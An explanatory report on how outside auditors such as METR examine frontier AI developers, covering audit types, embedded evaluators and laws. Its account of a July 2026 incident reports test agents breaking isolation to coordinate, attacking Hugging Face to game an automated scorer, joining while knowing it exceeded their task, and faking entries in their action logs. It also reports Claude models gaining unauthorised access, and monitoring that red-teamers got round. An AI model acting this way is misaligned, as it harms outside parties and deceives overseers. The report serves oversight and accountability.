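The evaluator in most of the cases below is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from developers, although it accepts free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. This removes one source of bias, but not the larger one found in the laboratory experiment on auditors, who were lenient because they had been chosen.

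*Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots rather than audits, and says that the tests, done under nondisclosure agreements, did not amount to meaningful oversight. Outsiders have since come to examine developers in several different ways, and developers can also use internal audit.

| | What the auditor sees | Who chooses the auditor | Who may publish | Power to stop a model |
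|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The company's records and procedures | The board, usually | Nobody outside; the report goes to the board | None, though the board has it |
| Testing before release | The model, sometimes with internal documents | The developer | The tester, within limits the developer sets | None |
| Investigation after an incident | Logs and staff the developer makes available | The developer | The investigator, after redactions | None |
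| Embedded evaluators | Internal systems and staff, over months | The developer | The evaluator, after narrower redactions | None |

### Internal audit

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes a permanent team inside each developer to check whether the developer's risk management works. The team would be independent of senior management and report directly to the board, typically to its audit committee.

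Schuett bases the proposal on the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies use. In the first line, the teams that make the product manage the risks of their own work. In the second, specialists such as compliance staff help and challenge those teams. The third line, internal audit, takes no part in the core business and tells the board whether the other two lines are doing their jobs.

An incident at OpenAI shows what such a team might look for. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents using an improvised message board, and on-call staff decided that the test they were running didn't need to stop, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Internal auditors could have checked beforehand who had authority to stop a test and what would oblige them to use it, and reported any gap to the directors.

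Schuett also suggests that internal audit could be a contact point for whistleblowers. A researcher could then take a complaint about the chief executive to internal audit as well as to a sympathetic director, the channel OpenAI's board relied on in 2023.

In the studies Schuett cites, internal audit is associated with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but these studies concern ordinary companies, and well-run companies may simply be more likely to have good auditors. Schuett accepts that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on people who can recognise bad practices. Its reports also stay inside the company. If the directors already agree with management, they may ignore an accurate report, and nobody outside will know.

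The proposal fits OpenAI's structure fairly well, because the part-time members of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee have no known staff of their own. An audit team reporting to that committee would give it information that management hadn't selected.

### Testing before release

A developer may let outsiders test a model shortly before releasing it. METR published summaries of such tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The developer supplies the model and decides how long the testers have it and whether to release it.

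Outside tests before release miss models that a developer never plans to release. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face as a research prototype for internal use only. A law requiring outside tests before every release would not have covered it.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had tested, also took part and accounted for about 5% of the agents. This doesn't show that METR's test was careless, because OpenAI had turned off the model's cyber safeguards for its own evaluation. The agents also behaved as they did partly because hundreds of them could communicate, and testing one agent at a time would be unlikely to reveal such behavior.

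METR designed the exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* to assess companies at regular intervals, whether or not they have a model to release. Several developers gave METR their most capable internal models, the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works), and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and the developer then approved what METR could disclose.

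METR has also tested the monitoring meant to catch misbehaving agents. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and METR reported the results in March 2026. In October it reported on a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, so the companies had been relying on weaker monitoring than they realised.

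### The investigation of the July 2026 attack

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began a set of cybersecurity tests using tens of thousands of agents, all meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Next Web reports that they ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

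OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to study how the agents had behaved. The resulting report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026, is the most detailed public example of what an outside investigation at an AI developer can and can't do.

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated program would score their work, rather than to steal the answers. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible and were looking for a way to pass anyway. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assignment but joined in regardless. Agents also researched how to alter the records of their own actions. METR found small faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though all looked like experiments and were easy to spot.

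Three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and examined about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A transcript of one million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Three people reading full-time for six eight-hour days could finish about three transcripts of that length.

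They therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR found that they made mistakes, including overlooking a large amount of data for one chart, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. METR noticed no lies, but wasn't confident that it would have detected any.

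The investigators also depended on OpenAI to choose the evidence. On their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out that this sample was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts covering nearly all the agents that had used the main message board. METR says the extra visits substantially deepened its understanding. If OpenAI had kept to the original plan of two days, METR would have published conclusions based on about a fifth of the transcripts it eventually saw.

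METR couldn't run the research prototype, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable precaution, but it prevented METR from testing how the model would have behaved with different instructions.

OpenAI also set the seven questions it asked METR to cover, about events between 26 June and 13 July. METR concentrated on the last week of that period. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether safeguards had worked, how well OpenAI had investigated and what it planned to fix. It also excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

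A board or regulator would most need answers to those excluded questions, but the public has mainly OpenAI's account of them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found its training had sometimes rewarded agents for using unintended methods, which may have encouraged the behaviour. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it, though OpenAI did ask the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings.

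METR could describe the terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report had more than 100. METR said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

METR also disclosed that it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its substantive conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry wouldn't face this trade-off. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants developers to log such incidents routinely and independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

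### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic. Sam Altman later made the same commitment for OpenAI. Evaluators with this access don't need an invitation after something goes wrong, and they can examine matters that management didn't think to mention.

Permanent access also helps with rare events. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Suppose each incident appeared in a single transcript. A visiting auditor who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had a chance of

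1 − (1 − 4/141,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2.8%

of finding even one. An evaluator who can search the whole collection has a much better chance.

Anthropic carried out part of its commitment on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with "employee-like access". Reuters reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing what they cover.

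Anthropic's other arrangements are more limited. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, and in October it was in early talks with Hugging Face.

In mid-October, OpenAI had still only promised its version, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR's list of publications, which runs to 5 November, includes only fixed-length projects at OpenAI, such as the three-week test of its monitoring. The clearest achievement by December was therefore that one outside team had a broad right of access at one company and a fairly strong right to publish.

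METR has done a longer study at Anthropic, which began before Amodei's September commitment and is separate from the embedded team. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. That is nearly 140 working days, compared with 18 for the investigation at OpenAI.

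The study was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused most of the increase.

The study also found that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the speedup had exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was arguably accurate, but it conveyed more confidence than Anthropic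 had.

The number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those models had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. Outsiders with only the public report could not have reached that judgment with much confidence.

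### Proposals for levels of audit

"Audit" can mean anything from spending two days with selected documents to working at a desk inside the company, so several organisations have tried to grade audits. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. The third adds employee-like access, and in October METR was the only evaluator in that tier.

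The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit founded by OpenAI's former head of policy research, Miles Brundage, proposed a different scale in January 2026, with four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and have to take some of the company's statements on trust. At the highest, they verify the company's claims continuously, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. The institute recommends the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

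Anthropic's tiers describe what a company gives an evaluator, whereas the institute's levels describe how much confidence a reader can have in the result. Broad access doesn't guarantee high confidence. METR has the broadest access that Anthropic offers, but it still can't see the models' architecture, and six people can't independently confirm everything that colleagues tell them. An auditor with less access might give more assurance on a narrow question, such as whether a safeguard was switched on, if it could collect the logs directly.

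A published scale would help boards and regulators ask for something specific. It would also make it harder for a company to describe a brief visit as an independent audit. But a level on that scale doesn't cover who chose the auditor or what happens after a bad report, so a law would have to settle these separately.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers have taken very different approaches. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table describes the 2025 versions of the two California bills. For SB 813, this is the version its sponsor introduced. AB 1405 concerns auditors of AI in general.

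| Measure | Who selects and pays the auditor | Access | Who receives the report | What follows from a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | The developer picks a private certifier approved by the attorney general, presumably at its own expense | Whatever the certifier's approved plan requires | The certifier, which reports yearly to the state | Loss of certification and of a defence against some injury lawsuits |
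| California AB 1405 | Left to the company or to other laws | None guaranteed | The audited company | Nothing for the company; people can report an auditor's misconduct to the state |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer, if it wants an audit; the Act doesn't require one | None guaranteed | No one by right; the state receives reports of serious incidents | Nothing directly; fines for breaking the Act's own rules, up to $1 million at first and $3 million later |
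| EU AI Act | The European Commission, which may appoint outside experts | The model, through an interface or other technical means, including source code | The Commission | Orders to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model; fines for disobedience |
| White House accord | The company | Whatever the company agrees to | No one by legal right | Nothing a court could enforce |

The European Commission is the only body in the table that can choose the evaluator, demand access and act on the result. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It may evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents a developer supplies aren't enough to establish compliance, or if it is investigating a risk large enough to affect the whole EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with an annual turnover of $50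 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, compared with New York's maximum of $1 million for a first violation.

The Commission may lack power over a prototype like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, even though the harm occurred outside the developer's own systems. The AI Act mainly regulates models that companies place on the European market, and it largely exempts research before that point.

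Certification under SB 813 would be voluntary, but a developer that kept its certificate would find it easier to defend itself in an injury lawsuit. This would give developers a reason to seek certification, but also to look for an undemanding certifier, much as bond issuers look for generous ratings. The attorney general could revoke a lax certifier's approval, but would need enough technical staff to identify the problem.

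AB 1405 would require auditors to register with the state and would set rules on conflicts of interest. It would be useful alongside a law that required audits, but it wouldn't give anyone a right to examine a developer.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord in September 2026. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A signatory that dismissed its auditor would face embarrassment but no penalty. The accord's main practical value may be to give shareholders, journalists and state officials a public promise to quote.

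### Secrets, scarce auditors and false reassurance

Developers' most common objection to deeper audits is that they could expose secrets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that explaining what was driving the acceleration would give other companies "a roadmap" and so worsen the risk METR was studying. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

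His argument is plausible, but a company protecting a commercial advantage would say the same thing, and outsiders can't tell which motive is behind it. The redactions also limit what readers can conclude from METR's findings. METR estimated the acceleration at 1.9 times the earlier rate when it used Anthropic's models alone, but 1.4 times when it included other developers' models. It offered more than one explanation for the gap, and readers can't do much to choose between them without the redacted evidence.

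Leaks from the auditor are a risk too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they hadn't reached sensitive information. As auditors gain access to several rival developers, they will become more attractive targets.

Both problems concern publication and storage more than access. A regulator could receive the full report under a duty of confidentiality, as bank supervisors do, while the public received a version with the redactions marked. METR already publishes a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But there is no second reader, independent of the company, who can see the full report and judge whether each redaction was necessary.

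A second objection is that there are too few qualified auditors. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He thought the team would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic had compared its arrangement to bank examination, and Krell pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

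The shortage also makes independence harder, because in a field this small auditors will often know the people they examine. METR, for example, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee. That connection isn't evidence of bias.

Funding can gradually ease the shortage of experts. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, and commercial companies such as Faculty are entering the field. Auditors can also save effort by checking things that don't require rare expertise, such as whether a company followed its own procedures. Waiting until enough experts exist would be a mistake, because people learn this work mostly by doing it, and developers control where that work can happen.

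Audits may also reassure people falsely, and this objection is harder to answer. On the forum LessWrong, readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* praised the investigators but criticized OpenAI's terms. One argued that OpenAI got the publicity of an independent investigation without real scrutiny, and that METR's future access depended on OpenAI's goodwill. That concern became stronger in November, when OpenAI cited the report in its response to California's lawsuit. The report didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards, which were central to the state's complaint.

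METR usually replies by stating its limits prominently, and it does so unusually well. A reader of the August report learns early on what was out of scope, who chose the dates and why the AI analysis might be wrong. But many people will see only a headline, or a company's remark that outsiders have reviewed the matter. Requiring companies to quote an audit's scope whenever they cite the audit would help, as would a ban on calling an investigation independent when the company under investigation wrote the questions.

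A limited audit is still better than no audit. Without METR, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of the agents' motives, and only Anthropic's claim that its acceleration was less than twofold.

### Whether audits have changed decisions

The clearest effects so far are on tests and disclosures. In 2025, METR made recommendations about OpenAI's safety experiments for gpt-oss, a set of models whose weights anyone can download, and METR's summary describes how OpenAI followed up. In August 2026, METR complained about the data it had received and persuaded OpenAI to supply more. A person familiar with Anthropic's negotiations told Reuters that the company had become more open during them. After METR's November study, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including how it measured up against its safety policy, and describe new safety and security measures.

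These are real gains in information and explanation, but in none of these cases did a developer cancel a release or stop a training run because an outside auditor objected. OpenAI paused some training in August while METR was still working, but OpenAI had discovered the attack itself and METR's remit didn't cover OpenAI's remedies, so the pause is poor evidence of METR's influence. METR's judgment that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a warning threshold didn't delay the company's stock market listing two weeks later, although an early warning isn't necessarily a reason to stop.

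The public record may be missing some cases. METR gives developers private reports, and a company that changed its plans after reading one might prefer not to say so. Fixes to the vulnerabilities METR found in both companies' monitoring are a likely example, because any sensible company would want to make them, and they would be much easier than delaying a model.

That difference in how much developers had to give up probably explains much of the pattern. They have accepted outsiders' advice where following it required little of them and served their own interests. Nobody has yet publicly tested whether they would accept advice that meant giving up a profitable release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can withhold its approval, has obtained delays. METR can only make requests, although it has seen far more of the developers' evidence than most directors have time to read.
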